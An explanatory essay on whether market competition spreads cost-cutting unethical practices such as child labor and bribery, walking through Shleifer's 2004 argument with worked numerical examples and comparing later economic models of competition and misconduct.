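# Does Competition Spread Unethical Practices That Cut Costs?

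## What does the theory say, and where does it come from?

Some business practices that most people condemn, such as employing children or bribing customs officers, also make goods cheaper to produce. Suppose one firm adopts such a practice and cuts its prices. Its rivals have to match those prices or lose their customers, and often the only way to match them is to copy the practice. The first firm may have acted out of greed, but the rest follow because of competition, including those whose owners are no greedier than anyone else and would rather not use the practice.

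Andrei Shleifer, an economist at Harvard, gave this argument its modern form. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), a five-page paper in the *American Economic Review*, he argues from five cases, with no equations or new data. Firms that hire children can pay less for labor and so undersell firms that hire only adults. Importers who bribe officials to reduce a tariff bring their goods in more cheaply than those who pay it in full. During the technology-stock bubble around 2000, companies bid up the pay of chief executives who could talk up the share price, because a high share price made it cheap to raise money. Companies overstated their earnings for much the same reason. Universities went into commercial sport, commercial research and online teaching because the income helped them compete for professors and students.

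### The concepts behind the argument

Competition here means rivalry among sellers that pushes the price towards the cost of production. For example, if two petrol stations face each other across a road and one drops its price by a few cents, drivers can see the sign and switch, so the other has to follow. Before long, neither charges much more than it spends on fuel, staff and upkeep.

Economists use "rent" to mean profit above what an owner needs to stay in business. The regulars at the only pub in a remote village have nowhere else to go, so the landlord can earn rent by charging more than he needs to keep the pub open. An owner who earns rent can afford to act on principle even when doing so costs money.

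A normal good is something people buy more of when their income rises and less of when it falls. Restaurant meals are a typical example.

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to get something. If a shopper buys free-range eggs when they cost fifty cents more than ordinary eggs, but buys ordinary eggs when the difference is a dollar, then the shopper's willingness to pay for free-range eggs is between fifty cents and a dollar extra.

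Shleifer combines these ideas by treating an owner's ethical conduct as a normal good, something he buys more of as his income rises. The owner of a shoe workshop who refuses to hire children gives up the wages he could have saved. When his rivals' lower costs bring down the price of shoes, his income falls, and he becomes less willing to give up those savings. Shleifer presents this as an assumption, and it is probably true of many people but certainly not all. Competition is harsher on an owner who would never hire children, because he goes out of business if he has no rents to cover his higher costs.

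### What counts as unethical

In this theory, an unethical practice is one that the surrounding society condemns, whether or not it is illegal or harmful on balance. Shleifer usually calls such conduct "censured," which is more accurate, and he says early on that he means neither to excuse nor to condemn the five practices.

He separates ethics from efficiency. An arrangement is efficient, roughly, when no change could help one person without hurting another. He thinks ethical behavior is often efficient because many ethical norms developed to support cooperation. People condemn corruption because a society works better when officials don't abuse the public's trust for private gain. The norm against employing children comes partly from a wider concern about the strong abusing the weak.

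But ethical norms don't always serve society well, and Shleifer gives several examples. A norm can last after the reasons for it are gone. A ban on lending at interest may have made sense a thousand years ago but would do great damage to a modern economy. A norm can also suit an ideal society better than the one people live in. Child labor may be a bad idea wherever families can borrow money and send their children to decent schools. But for many families in poor countries, he argues, the alternative is malnutrition and disease, and banning the work doesn't provide food or schooling. He also thinks that interest groups manufacture some norms, and he attributes the slogan "Buy American!" and campaigns for a living wage to labor unions serving their own members. Many readers will disagree with him about the living wage, but his general point doesn't depend on that example, since the dominant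 ethic of a society has at various times included racism and antisemitism.

In that last example, an employer who hires from a despised minority behaves "unethically" in this sense if most people in his society disapprove. (Gary Becker's 1957 study of discrimination, on which Shleifer builds, concerns this kind of employer.) If competition spreads his practice, most people today would call that progress. So evidence that competition spreads a censured practice does not by itself show that anyone should stop it.

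Shleifer sets efficiency aside because he is asking why practices spread, and the answer doesn't depend on whether they are harmful. His argument requires only a practice that cuts costs and an owner who would rather avoid it. Near the end, he returns to efficiency and offers a possible defense of each of his five cases. For example, bribes may let small businesses get around unreasonable rules, and high pay may draw the best managers to young, growing firms. Looser accounting may help investors see that a new company's losses are temporary, and commercial income may help a university do its proper work. He doesn't test any of these possibilities.

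### How well the five cases fit

Child labor is the clearest case. If children cost less than adults for the same output, a firm that hires them lowers the market price for every firm. Shleifer adds that the pressure can also come from workers. Families compete for food and status, and parents who send their children to work gain an advantage that other parents may feel they have to match.

In earlier work with the economist Robert Vishny, Shleifer distinguished two kinds of bribe. In one, an official takes money to let a firm pay less tax than it owes. This lowers the firm's costs, so competition spreads it, and neither side has a reason to go to the police because both gain. In the other, an official demands extra money for a permit the firm is already entitled to. This raises the firm's costs and gives it every reason to complain, so the theory predicts that competition among firms should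 not spread it. Yet it is common, and Shleifer suggests that competition among officials spreads it instead, since in some countries senior officials auction off the posts in which a person can collect bribes, and an honest candidate cannot afford the price.

Executive pay and earnings manipulation fit the basic theory less closely, because in these cases firms compete for investors' money. If a manager is unusually good at raising investors' hopes, shareholders can sell at the inflated price, or the company can use its overvalued shares to buy other companies. Shareholders may therefore be willing to pay a great deal for a manager who adds nothing to profits. Flattering accounts can also inflate the share price. Shleifer argues that some young technology firms, which covered their running costs by issuing new shares, may have needed creative accounting to survive. Older firms with a low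 share price could be taken over by a rival with a higher one.

Commercial activity by universities fits the theory least well because it raises revenue rather than cutting costs. It involves no falling price and no owner whose income shrinks, only the general pattern of rivals who cannot give up an advantage without falling behind. Shleifer takes most of his facts here from a 2003 book by Derek Bok, a former president of Harvard, who regretted the trend and also blamed competition for it.

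All five cases illustrate the broad claim that people under competitive pressure copy whatever helps their rivals. The narrower claim, that falling prices make owners poorer and so less willing to pay for ethical conduct, fits child labor and tax-reducing bribes much better than the other three. Shleifer picked the cases to illustrate the argument, so they can't show how often it holds.

### Three remedies and a hopeful ending

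In the second half of the paper, Shleifer considers three remedies a society could try, in order of how much force they involve, and doubts all of them.

Some economists expect markets to correct unethical practices by themselves in the long run. They argue that firms employing only adults will be able to charge more once the public turns against child labor, and that investors will learn to avoid companies with dishonest accounts. Shleifer is unconvinced because, in the short run, "people want cheaper shoes, and most do not care who makes ...", and a subcontractor who waits for customers to change their minds will go out of business before they do.

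Moral appeals, including boycotts, work better on firms that earn rents, meaning more than they need to survive. Protesters can push Nike to refuse child labor because its brand name earns it rents. The richest universities can likewise afford to turn down some commercial money. A firm without rents may agree with the protesters and still be unable to do what they ask. This badly limits moral appeals, because the firms under the most pressure to adopt a practice are the least able to refuse it.

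Regulation is the most coercive remedy, and Shleifer expects little from it where the state is weak. Governments already ban many kinds of bribery, and rich countries ban child labor. But he thinks a government that fights a cost-cutting practice will probably lose, and he takes the persistence of corruption and child labor as partial evidence. The qualification about weak states matters because a law that inspectors enforce changes every rival's costs at once.

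Shleifer admits that all this leads to a "fairly depressing conclusion", especially as globalization has made competition more intense. But he argues that competition also drives innovation and growth, and that richer societies will pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and through better enforcement. Their ideas of what is ethical also tend to improve. He therefore concludes that competition is likely to favor ethical behavior in the long run.

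The ending is less contradictory than it looks because it involves two different incomes. Competition lowers the income of an owner in a crowded industry, perhaps within months, but raises the income of the whole society over decades. The paper doesn't estimate which effect is larger, or how long it takes for the gain to outweigh the loss.

### Older versions of the idea

*The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) traces the view that markets are good for morals to eighteenth-century writers such as Hume and Montesquieu, who thought that commerce creates trust between strangers. It traces the hostile view of markets to Karl Marx.

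Marx makes an argument much like the first half of Shleifer's paper. In a chapter of *Capital Volume One* on the length of the working day, he describes employers who wear out their workers, many of them children. He says that this does not depend on "the good or ill will of the individual capitalist", and that competition confronts each capitalist with "external coercive laws". He cites an 1863 petition in which 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked for a law to limit children's work. The firms deplored the evils of the trade and said that no agreement among manufacturers could prevent them. Marx later added the case of mill owners in Blackburn who agreed to shorten working hours for a fixed period that ended in late 1871. The wealthier owners used the drop in output to expand their own business at the expense of the small employers. Marx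 saw the pressure as an inherent law of capitalist production, whereas Shleifer thinks growth can eventually outweigh it.

The idea also had supporters outside the left. Winston Churchill, then a Liberal, told the House of Commons in April 1909 that in the "sweated" trades, where workers had no organization and no bargaining power, "the good employer is undercut by the bad" and the bad employer by the worst (reprinted in Tax Research UK, *On the need for wage councils*, 2016). A dozen years before Shleifer, the economists Baumol and Batey Blackman asked in *Perfect Markets and Easy Virtue* (1992) whether companies in competitive markets can afford social responsibility at all.

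The economist George Akerlof described a similar-looking way for bad conduct to drive out good, but it works differently. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof 1970) starts from used cars, whose sellers know their quality while buyers do not. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that each owner values a car at exactly its quality, and that buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. Every car ought to be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of one half and is worth only three quarters to a buyer. At any price *p*, the average car on offer is worth at most ¾*p* to a buyer, so nobody trades.

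Akerlof applies this to dishonesty in general. When some traders pass off bad goods as good ones, buyers will pay less for all goods, and honest sellers leave the market. In one of his examples, sellers in Indian bazaars mixed rice with stones of the same color and shape as the grains. He points out that the cost of such cheating includes the honest business it prevents as well as the cheated customers' losses.

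In Akerlof's market, dishonest sellers harm customers who would pay for the honest product but cannot recognize it. A reliable inspection or guarantee can therefore bring honest sellers back. In Shleifer's example, buyers may know that children made the shoes and buy them because they are cheap. A label would help an owner who refuses to hire children only if enough buyers were willing to pay the higher price.

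## How does competition make an unwilling owner adopt the practice?

A rival's lower prices can change what an unwilling owner does in two ways. Through the income channel, falling prices reduce his income until he decides that refusing is no longer worth the cost, although he could still afford it. Through the exit channel, prices fall so far that he cannot cover his costs without the practice, so he has to adopt it or close. Shleifer includes both channels in his account of child labor, describing the income channel in parentheses as what happens "in a less extreme world".

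How the practice spread matters to anyone who wants to stop it. If owners changed their minds about it, higher profits might lead them to give it up. But if the scrupulous owners left the trade, the people now running it may never have minded the practice, and higher profits would not lead them to stop.

### A worked example

Shleifer's argument is verbal, and the figures here are added to illustrate it. A pair of shoes costs $10 to make with adult labor and $8 with child labor, so the cost saving, *k*, is $2. Each firm sells the same number of pairs whatever its owner decides. At a price of *p* dollars, an owner earns *p* − 8 on each pair if he hires children and *p* − 10 if he doesn't, so refusing costs him $2 a pair at every price.

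Because Shleifer treats ethical conduct as a normal good, the amount an owner will give up for it has to rise with his income. The simplest rule of this kind is a fixed share. Suppose an owner refuses as long as refusing costs at most a share *s* of the income he could earn with child labor. He then refuses when 2 ≤ *s*(*p* − 8), which is the same as

*p* ≥ 8 + 2/*s*.

Suppose three shoe firm owners differ in how much of their income they will give up to avoid hiring children: Ann will give up a quarter (*s* = 0.25), Ben half (*s* = 0.5) and Carla four fifths (*s* = 0.8). Ann therefore refuses to hire children when shoes sell for $16 or more, Ben when they sell for $12 or more, and Carla when they sell for $10.50 or more. Shoes sell for $17 at first, so all three employ only adults. Then firms that hire children enter the trade, and the price starts to fall.

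| Price | Income per pair with children | Income per pair with adults | Share of income that refusing costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | $9 | $7 | 22% | All three refuse |
| $13 | $5 | $3 | 40% | Ann gives in |
| $11.50 | $3.50 | $1.50 | 57% | Ben gives in |
| $10.20 | $2.20 | $0.20 | 91% | Carla gives in |

All three could still make money with adult workers when they gave in. Ann, for example, could have earned $3 a pair. Competition still left her a choice, since Ben and Carla faced the same price and kept refusing. Her principles also stayed the same, if *s* measures them. She was always willing to give up a quarter of her income, but at a price of $13 that no longer covered the $2.

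This result depends on the assumption that willingness to pay rises with income. An owner who would give up $3 a pair on principle, rich or poor, would still refuse after the fall from $17 to $10.20, because refusing still costs only $2. Competition could then spread the practice only by driving him out of the market.

Fixed sales also matter because they keep the cost of refusing at $2 a pair while the owner's income shrinks. If he lost customers by refusing instead, each lost customer would matter less to him as his profit per pair fell. Dewatripont and Tirole show that this effect can cancel the pressure to behave worse when prices can move freely.

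The price also has to fall. Suppose only one owner in the trade is willing to hire children, and his workshop can make a thousand pairs in a market for a hundred thousand. He has no reason to cut his price, since he can sell everything he makes at $17 and keep the extra $2. The other owners come under pressure only if firms like his can expand or enough new ones enter.

### When refusing means closing

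Dan would give up all his income from shoes before he hired a child, so his *s* is 1 and his threshold is $10. At a price of $10.20 he still earns 20 cents a pair. At $9.50 he loses 50 cents a pair. He could earn $1.50 a pair by hiring children, but he won't, so he closes.

Income from another source can keep an owner going longer. Suppose Carla also collects rent on a building, equal to $1 for every pair of shoes she sells. Her threshold drops from $10.50 to $9.50. At that price she loses 50 cents on each pair and covers the loss with half of the rent.

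Basu, McGavock and Zhang (2013), in *When Competition Corrupts*, a World Bank working paper, give a formal model of the exit channel. The law in their model requires every firm to spend a fixed sum, *L*, on environmental safeguards, but a firm can pay a smaller bribe to avoid this. (They set the bribe at zero to simplify the algebra.) Honest owners always pay for the safeguards and corrupt owners always bribe. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output *Q* rises, so that *P* = *a* − *bQ*. Each unit costs *c* to make. With *n* firms in the industry, each one earns

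(*a* − *c*)² / (*b*(*n* + 1)²)

before paying for the safeguards. This amount shrinks quickly as firms enter, while *L* stays the same. An honest owner breaks even when *n* reaches (*a* − *c*)/√(*Lb*) − 1, and in a more crowded industry only corrupt owners remain.

In a made-up example, the price is $110 minus total output, each unit costs $10 to make, and safeguards cost each firm $100. With four firms, each earns $400 before safeguards, so an honest owner clears $300. With nine, he breaks even. A tenth firm lowers the price only from $20 to about $19, but the honest owner now loses about $17, while one who skips the safeguards still earns about $83.

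Few people are simply honest or corrupt, so Basu and colleagues also let owners differ in their psychological cost of bribing, *h*, which can be anywhere between zero and infinity. An owner whose *h* is below *L* bribes even in an uncrowded industry, because the guilt would bother him less than paying for safeguards. An owner whose *h* is above *L* never bribes. Until the industry reaches the critical size, the share of firms that bribe stays constant on average. Beyond that size, every owner who would have paid for safeguards stays out, so the share jumps to 100% rather than rising gradually. Some owners who would have bribed also stay out. With ten firms in the industry, a bribe-payer earns $83, so a person whose *h* is $90 would not enter.

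No owner in this model changes his conduct. His *h* is the same whether he is rich or poor, and competition changes only who is in business. Ann, Ben and Carla, by contrast, stay in business and adopt the practice one at a time. So a slow rise in an unethical practice fits the income channel better, and a sudden one fits the exit channel. This pattern isn't a reliable guide, though, because honest firms with different costs would close at different times, which would also make the rise look gradual.

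Basu and colleagues point to India's ration shops, which receive cheap grain from the government to sell to poor households at a low official price. An honest shopkeeper earns too little to make the business worth running, while a corrupt one sells the grain illegally at the market price. Thin margins keep honest people out of the trade in this example, but the official price, rather than competition between shops, seems to make the margins thin.

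### Adding a premium and a penalty

Two things can offset the cost saving. Customers may pay an ethical premium, *m*, for shoes they know adults made, and the state may impose an expected penalty, *f*, on firms that hire children. If an owner sells 1,000 pairs a month and has a one-in-twenty chance each month of a $20,000 fine, his expected penalty is $1 a pair.

The economist Gary Becker based his theory of crime on this kind of calculation. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (Becker 1992), he recalls being late for a student's examination and parking illegally after weighing the cost of a parking lot against the chance and size of a ticket.

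With both levers in place, an owner who hires children earns *p* − 8 − *f* on each pair, and one who refuses earns *p* + *m* − 10. Refusing now costs 2 − *f* − *m*, and the owner refuses when

*p* ≥ 8 + *f* + (2 − *f* − *m*)/*s*.

If Ben, whose *s* is 0.5, faces an expected penalty of $1 and no premium, his threshold is 8 + 1 + 1/0.5, or $11, compared with $12 before. At $11 he would earn $2 a pair employing children and $1 employing adults, so refusing to employ children would cost him half his income.

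A $1 premium with no penalty lowers his threshold further, to $10. Both the premium and the penalty cut his cost of refusing from $2 to $1, but the penalty also reduces what he could earn with child labor, and his willingness to pay is a share of that income. The same $1 penalty lowers Carla's threshold by only 25 cents, from $10.50 to $10.25, and Ann's by $3, from $16 to $13. In this example, a small penalty lowers the threshold most for the owners who care least about avoiding child labor.

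Premiums and penalties don't fully protect an owner while *f* and *m* add up to less than $2. With a penalty of $1, a firm that hires children has costs of $9 a pair, so it can still push the price below the $10 that Dan needs. Once *f* and *m* add up to more than $2, hiring children costs more than it saves. Owners who don't care about ethics then have a reason to hire adults, and competition discourages hiring children. Evidence is needed to determine whether real premiums and penalties ever get that large.

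### Bribes, official posts and families

A bribe that reduces a tax works like child labor in the shoe example. If an importer owes $2 in duty on each pair and a customs officer will let the shipment through for 10 cents a pair, then *k* is $1.90. *Corruption*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Oslo, gives two examples from Shleifer's earlier work with Vishny. Importers who pay customs duty will not survive if some truckers pay a small bribe at the border instead, and landlords who pay their property tax will not survive in a city where the others bribe their way out of it.

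The savings can be very large. Researchers who studied African ports summarized their findings in *Doing business with corruption*, published by the South African campaign group Corruption Watch. At Maputo in Mozambique, importers who evaded tariffs often paid bribes of only 0.2% of the tariff due, or $2 on a tariff bill of $1,000. An owner who pays the full $1,000 needs either high profits to absorb the cost or customers who are unusually willing to accept higher prices.

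A bribe for a permit raises a firm's costs, so in terms of the shoe example its *k* is negative. *Corruption and firm behavior*, a paper on bribes at ports, found that firms used a corrupt port more when the bribes lowered their costs and less when the bribes raised them. This fits Shleifer's distinction, but it doesn't show that competition caused the bribery.

Competition might even shrink the bribes that officials extort. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *What Is the Effect of Market Competition on Corruption?* sets out the reasoning that firms in crowded markets have thin profits and so little for an official to take.

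The auctions of official posts that Shleifer blames for permit bribes shut out honest candidates. Suppose a customs post is worth $100 a month more than the next best job to an honest person, and $2,000 a month more to someone who takes bribes. If a senior official sells the post to the highest bidder, the honest candidate drops out at $100. Tilenbaeva (2023) concludes in *Lecture 13*, a set of teaching slides, that the best bribe collectors win because they can offer their superiors the most. This works like the exit channel, except that honest candidates never get the post in the first place.

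Competition for posts at auction favors corrupt bidders, but competition between officials who already have posts can reduce bribery. If several officials sell the same permit, an applicant can go to whoever asks for the smallest bribe. In theory, this drives the bribe down to zero, according to the University of Oslo notes.

Parents can face the same pressure as shoe manufacturers. In a hypothetical village, families bid for the best plots of land to rent. One family sends a child to work and uses the wages to outbid a neighbor. The neighbor does the same to get the plot back, and soon every child is working and the landlord collects higher rents, while each family has roughly the land it started with. Parents who would rather keep a child in school now lose their plot if they do, much as Ben loses his income if he refuses. Shleifer blames such rivalry for some child labor but gives no evidence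 on how often it happens.

### Competing for investors and students

Executive pay and inflated earnings fit the theory if the cost of raising money counts as one of a firm's costs. Suppose a company worth $500 million has 10 million shares and needs to raise $100 million. At the honest price of $50 a share, it must issue 2 million new shares. If a persuasive chief executive can double the price to $100, it needs to issue only 1 million. Either way, the company is worth $600 million once it has the cash. The original shareholders own five sixths of it if the new shares sell at $50, a stake worth $500 million, and ten elevenths if they sell at $100, a stake worth about $545 million.

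The executive has moved about $45 million from new investors to old ones, so the old investors could pay him several million and still keep most of the gain. Inflated earnings also transfer money from new investors to old ones, but through an accountant's work rather than an executive's persuasion.

A company that refuses is pressured mainly by the threat of exit. In Shleifer's account, young firms risk running out of cash and older ones risk a takeover. But the evidence he cites could reflect greed as well as competition. Companies tended to report especially good earnings just before making acquisitions, when a high share price helps the firm, and just before their executives exercised stock options, when it helps the executives.

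At universities the practice raises revenue rather than cutting costs, but turning down $2 million from commercial research leaves a university as much worse off as overspending by $2 million. When one university spends its sports income on better laboratories and higher salaries, the others have to spend more to keep their professors. Their budgets then buy less, even though the price of a degree hasn't fallen. A large endowment helps, as Carla's rent helps her, but Shleifer thinks even the richest private universities can only delay commercialization, because they compete so hard for professors and students.

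### The link to discrimination

Shleifer calls his analysis closely related to Becker's theory of discrimination. In an encyclopedia entry, *Discrimination, Economic*, Becker measures the strength of a prejudice by how much money or other resources a person will give up to satisfy it. Suppose that workers from a minority are as productive as everyone else but earn less, so that a pair of shoes costs $8 to make with minority workers and $10 with others. An owner who refuses to hire from the minority gives up $2 a pair. If *s* now stands for the share of income that Ann, Ben and Carla will give up for a prejudice, the thresholds are the same as before. They start hiring minority workers when the price of a pair falls to $13, $11.50 and $10.20 respectively, and a prejudiced owner as stubborn as Dan goes out of business when it falls below $10.

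In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) argued that a businessman whose preferences have nothing to do with productive efficiency imposes higher costs on himself, and that in a free market his competitors will tend to drive him out. Friedman presented this as a merit of markets, and most readers would agree when the preference is for racial discrimination. But Dan's refusal to hire children is also a preference that raises his costs. Competition makes both preferences harder to keep, regardless of whether they are good.

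Some evidence on discrimination resembles the income channel. The Cato Institute's *Does Competition Reduce Discrimination?* describes a study of American college football in the 1970s, which found that weak teams were more likely to integrate than strong ones, probably because they needed talented players. A winning team could do without that talent, as Ann could keep to her principles at $17. Losing teams may also have had more to gain from each good recruit, which would mean that prejudice hurt them more, rather than that they were less able to bear the same harm.

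The economists Sandra Black and Elizabeth Brainerd tested Becker's theory, the magazine Reason reports. In manufacturing sectors dominated by a few large firms, the pay gap between men and women narrowed as foreign competition increased. Black and Brainerd concluded that trade had forced employers to give up some costly discrimination.

In his Nobel lecture, Becker says that discrimination by customers and fellow workers matters far more than discrimination by employers, and that there is no general reason to expect competition to end it. Friedman gives the example of a grocer whose customers don't want a black clerk to serve them. The grocer may not be prejudiced himself, but he loses business if he hires one. His customers are paying for discrimination, as other customers might pay for shoes made by adults. Competition works against the owner's private preferences and tends to serve whatever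 preferences his customers will pay for.

Becker also points out that if a law or a union stops the pay of minority workers from falling below that of others, employers can discriminate at no cost, and may do so more. By the same reasoning, a rule that children must earn as much as adults for the same output would reduce *k* to zero, and an owner like Ann could refuse to hire them without losing money.

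Becker adds that people in several countries have persuaded their governments to protect them from the "unfair" competition of minorities. The Staffordshire potters who wanted a law limiting children's work were also asking for protection from cheaper labor, though for a better reason.

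## When would stronger competition improve conduct instead?

The shoe example assumes that every workshop keeps selling the same number of pairs however many rivals it has, and that an owner gives up less for his principles as his income falls. In most trades, though, a firm sells less when new firms arrive, so it also saves less by hiring children. And some owners may care about child labor just as much when they are poor.

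### Smaller sales make cheating less rewarding

Baumann and Friehe (2016), in *Competitive Pressure and Corporate Crime*, study firms that can break the law to lower their costs. As in Becker's model of crime, each firm weighs the gain from a crime against the expected penalty. The firms compete in a standard model called the Salop circle, where they are equally spaced around a circle and customers are spread evenly between them. Each customer prefers the nearest firm but will travel farther for a lower price. Competition gets stronger if there are more firms on the circle, or if customers mind the distance less, which makes the firms' products closer substitutes.

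In a simplified version with made-up numbers, 10,000 customers each buy one pair of shoes a month, and traveling all the way around the circle would cost a customer $20. With five workshops, all hiring adults, the price settles $4 above cost and each workshop sells 2,000 pairs. If one owner secretly hires children, he saves $2 a pair. His best response is to cut his price by $1, which brings him 500 more customers. With ten workshops, all hiring adults, the price settles $2 above cost and each sells 1,000 pairs.

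| Monthly profit of one workshop | Five workshops | Ten workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring adults | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Hiring children, no penalty | $12,500 | $4,500 |
| Hiring children, expected fine of $3,000 | $9,500 | $1,500 |
| Hiring children, expected fine of 40% of profit | $7,500 | $2,700 |

Under the $3,000 fine, hiring children is profitable when there are five workshops but not when there are ten, because each owner saves $2 on far fewer pairs. The fine that takes 40% of profit has the opposite effect, deterring an owner with $8,000 of honest profit but not one with only $2,000, who has little to lose. In Baumann and Friehe's full model, too, more firms mean less crime when the fine is fixed, and stronger competition of either kind always means more crime when the fine is proportional to profits.

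Closer substitutes are harder to judge, and Baumann and Friehe find that under a fixed fine they may increase or decrease crime. In the simplified version, if there are *N* customers, *n* workshops and a travel cost of *t*, and a share *λ* of rivals already hire children, then an owner who hires them gains

*N* × (*k*/*n* + *k*²(1 − 2*λ*)/4*t*)

before any fine. The first term is the saving on his usual sales, which shrinks as firms enter. The second comes from the customers he wins or loses through his price. When few rivals hire children, a lower travel cost makes cheating more tempting, because a small price cut draws in many customers. Once more than half of them do, it makes cheating less tempting. An owner who still hires adults has by then lost so many customers that he has few pairs left to save on.

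Guilt can work like a fixed fine. Suppose an owner would give up $3,000 a month to avoid hiring children, whether two or twenty. If he sells 2,000 pairs a month, refusing costs him $4,000, so he hires them. If he sells 1,000, refusing costs only $2,000, so he refuses. Dewatripont and Tirole derive this result for owners who judge an act by whether it is right in itself, rather than by how much harm it does. They add that the effect depends on why competition increased. New entrants reduce each firm's sales and so make refusing cheaper, while stricter antitrust enforcement can lead each firm to sell more, which makes refusing more expensive.

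With the environmental safeguards in the last section, honest owners paid the fixed cost instead, and they could no longer afford it when their sales fell.

### Profit per customer can matter more than the number of rivals

Two British scandals show why it is hard to link misconduct to the number of competitors. More than 6,600 firms were active in the market for payment protection insurance in 2008, and aggressive selling of the policies to borrowers eventually cost the industry tens of billions of pounds. But the banks that rigged Libor, a benchmark interest rate, belonged to panels of seven to 18 banks. Thanassoulis (2021), in *Competition and Misconduct*, gives both examples and builds a model in which misconduct can occur with many competitors or few.

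In Thanassoulis's model, customers choose a firm, and the firm then decides privately how much extra to take from each of them by cheating. The owner weighs the extra profit against guilt and the chance of a conviction, which costs the firm a share of its profit. If a new firm enters and prices stay the same, each existing firm loses customers, so it gains less by cheating, but it also harms fewer people and has less profit for a court to take. Thanassoulis shows that these changes cancel out, so each customer is cheated by the same amount as before.

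Stronger competition can worsen conduct when it lowers prices. Suppose a financial adviser's guilt cancels half the benefit of every dollar she takes by cheating. Each dollar she takes per client adds one percentage point to her chance of conviction, which would cost her all her profit. If her fee is $30 above her costs per client, her best choice is to take $10 from each client. If competition cuts that margin to $20, she takes $15, because a conviction would now cost her less.

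When a new firm enters, an existing firm may keep only the customers who strongly prefer its product, and it may then do better by raising its price. Thanassoulis calls this a niche market, as opposed to a mass market, where firms cut prices to win customers back. He cites credit cards and mutual funds as products that have kept high margins despite hundreds of competitors. In a niche market, entry raises margins and reduces misconduct. The circle model excludes this possibility, which helps explain why Baumann and Friehe find that a fine proportional to profits always works less well as competition increases.

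In a mass market, Thanassoulis agrees with Shleifer that competition makes conduct worse, but for a different reason. Owners in his model feel just as guilty when they are poor, but competition leaves them with less profit at risk. He calls the idea that wealthier people are more ethical "debatable."

Customers who expect to be cheated can prevent cheating by distrusting low prices. In Thanassoulis's model, if every customer expects cheating, no firm cheats once each dollar it takes by cheating does at least $2 of harm. A scrupulous firm can also improve its rival's conduct. It charges more because it cheats less, and in a mass market its rival raises prices too, so the rival has more profit to lose.

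Thanassoulis treats some kinds of misconduct differently because they provoke an immediate emotional reaction, and he suggests money laundering is one. He assumes that the guilt in these cases is a fixed amount, so a firm with few customers finds cheating not worth it, as with the owner who would give up $3,000 a month. A market with many small firms is then always free of misconduct. With a handful of competitors, the same market can settle into either honesty or widespread misconduct. He draws on brain-imaging studies for the distinction between emotional and reasoned dilemmas, but says that his sorting of financial crimes into the two groups is conjecture.

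### Why competition might not matter at all

Dewatripont and Tirole assume that an owner's concern for ethics doesn't depend on her income. Each supplier in their model chooses a price and a level of ethical conduct, *a*. Better conduct does good worth *W*(*a*) per unit sold, and the supplier values each dollar of that good at *α* dollars of her own profit. It also changes the unit cost, *c*(*a*), and the product's appeal to customers. If better conduct puts customers off as much as a price rise of *φ*(*a*) would, they respond to the price plus *φ*(*a*).

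Customers may dislike ethical conduct. A patient who wants an unnecessary opioid prescription prefers a careless doctor, and an official who wants a bribe prefers a contractor who will pay one. *φ*(*a*) falls as conduct improves if customers are ethical, and stays the same if they are indifferent.

Suppose a supplier improves her conduct slightly and adjusts her price so that customers are exactly as happy as before. She sells the same amount, so she only has to compare the gains and costs on each unit. Her best choice satisfies

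*αW*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + *φ*′(*a*),

where the marks denote the effect of a small improvement in conduct. The left side is what the improvement is worth to her, and the right side is what it adds to her costs plus the price cut needed to keep her customers. The amount she sells has dropped out, and so has anything about her rivals. Dewatripont and Tirole call this the irrelevance result.

If customers don't care who makes their shoes, and hiring children saves between $1.50 and $3 a pair, an owner who would give up $3 a pair to avoid child labor, regardless of her wealth, hires adults whether she sells 100 pairs or 100,000. An owner who would give up only $1.50 hires children even if she has no competitors, and the extra profit from a monopoly wouldn't change her decision.

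A strict doctor loses more patients when there are more doctors to choose from, but each patient also brings in less profit, because competition has lowered fees. If her strictness puts patients off as much as a $1 increase in her fee would, she can keep them by charging $1 less. That costs her $1 per patient however many competitors she has.

The result also applies when a supplier reasons that "someone else will do it if I don't." If she cares about the industry's total harm, she might worry about losing customers to a worse rival, but she can keep them by adjusting her price. The result also holds when firms compete by choosing quantities, and even when they collude, because a cartel in the model chooses the same conduct as its members would if they competed.

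Stronger competition would improve conduct only if three conditions hold. Suppliers must care about harm in proportion to how much they sell, unlike the owner with a fixed amount of guilt. The cost of better conduct must also rise in proportion to sales, so it can't be a fixed cost like that of the safeguards. And prices must be free to change.

Whether the result or Shleifer's argument is more realistic depends largely on *α*. If an owner would pay less to avoid child labor as she gets poorer, *α* falls with the price of shoes, and competition makes her conduct worse, as Shleifer argues. This seems likely for someone who lives off a single workshop, but less likely for a shareholder with small stakes in hundreds of companies, whose income hardly depends on the price of shoes.

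#### Where prices cannot move

Stronger competition improves conduct when firms can't compete on price and their customers want ethical service. Regulators fix the price of many taxi rides and medical visits, for example, so firms have to attract customers in other ways. If customers want an unethical service, more competition makes conduct worse. *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, a study of American vehicle emissions tests, describes inspection stations that attract drivers by passing cars that should fail.

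Raising the fixed price can also worsen conduct when customers want the unethical service. A doctor who earns more from each visit loses more when a patient goes elsewhere, so she has a stronger reason to write the prescription the patient wants. By Shleifer's argument, however, higher fees would make it easier for her to refuse.

A supplier also can't keep cutting her price once it reaches her costs. The owner who values adult labor at $3 a pair would accept a loss of 50 cents a pair, but she has to cover her bills. If the price falls to $9.50, she can break even by having children make a quarter of her shoes. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, highly ethical suppliers compromise this way, and so do non-profit organizations, which have no profits to give up.

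If customers prefer unethical conduct and competition is intense enough, every supplier ends up behaving almost as unethically as the least ethical one. A single profit-seeking entrant can cause this in a market that had only non-profits. Dewatripont and Tirole therefore recommend protecting non-profits from such rivals in sectors like health care, rather than weakening competition in general. Their model removes Shleifer's income channel but keeps something close to his exit channel.

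### Reputation and the rents behind it

Competition might also make misconduct more expensive for the firm. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Do Product Market Threats Discipline Corporate Misconduct?*, argue that when customers and employees have good alternatives, they can leave a firm that has cheated them. People it hasn't harmed can also leave more easily if they disapprove of its conduct or come to distrust it, as when customers abandon a company that mistreats its workers. Rivals add to this risk by publicizing each other's wrongdoing.

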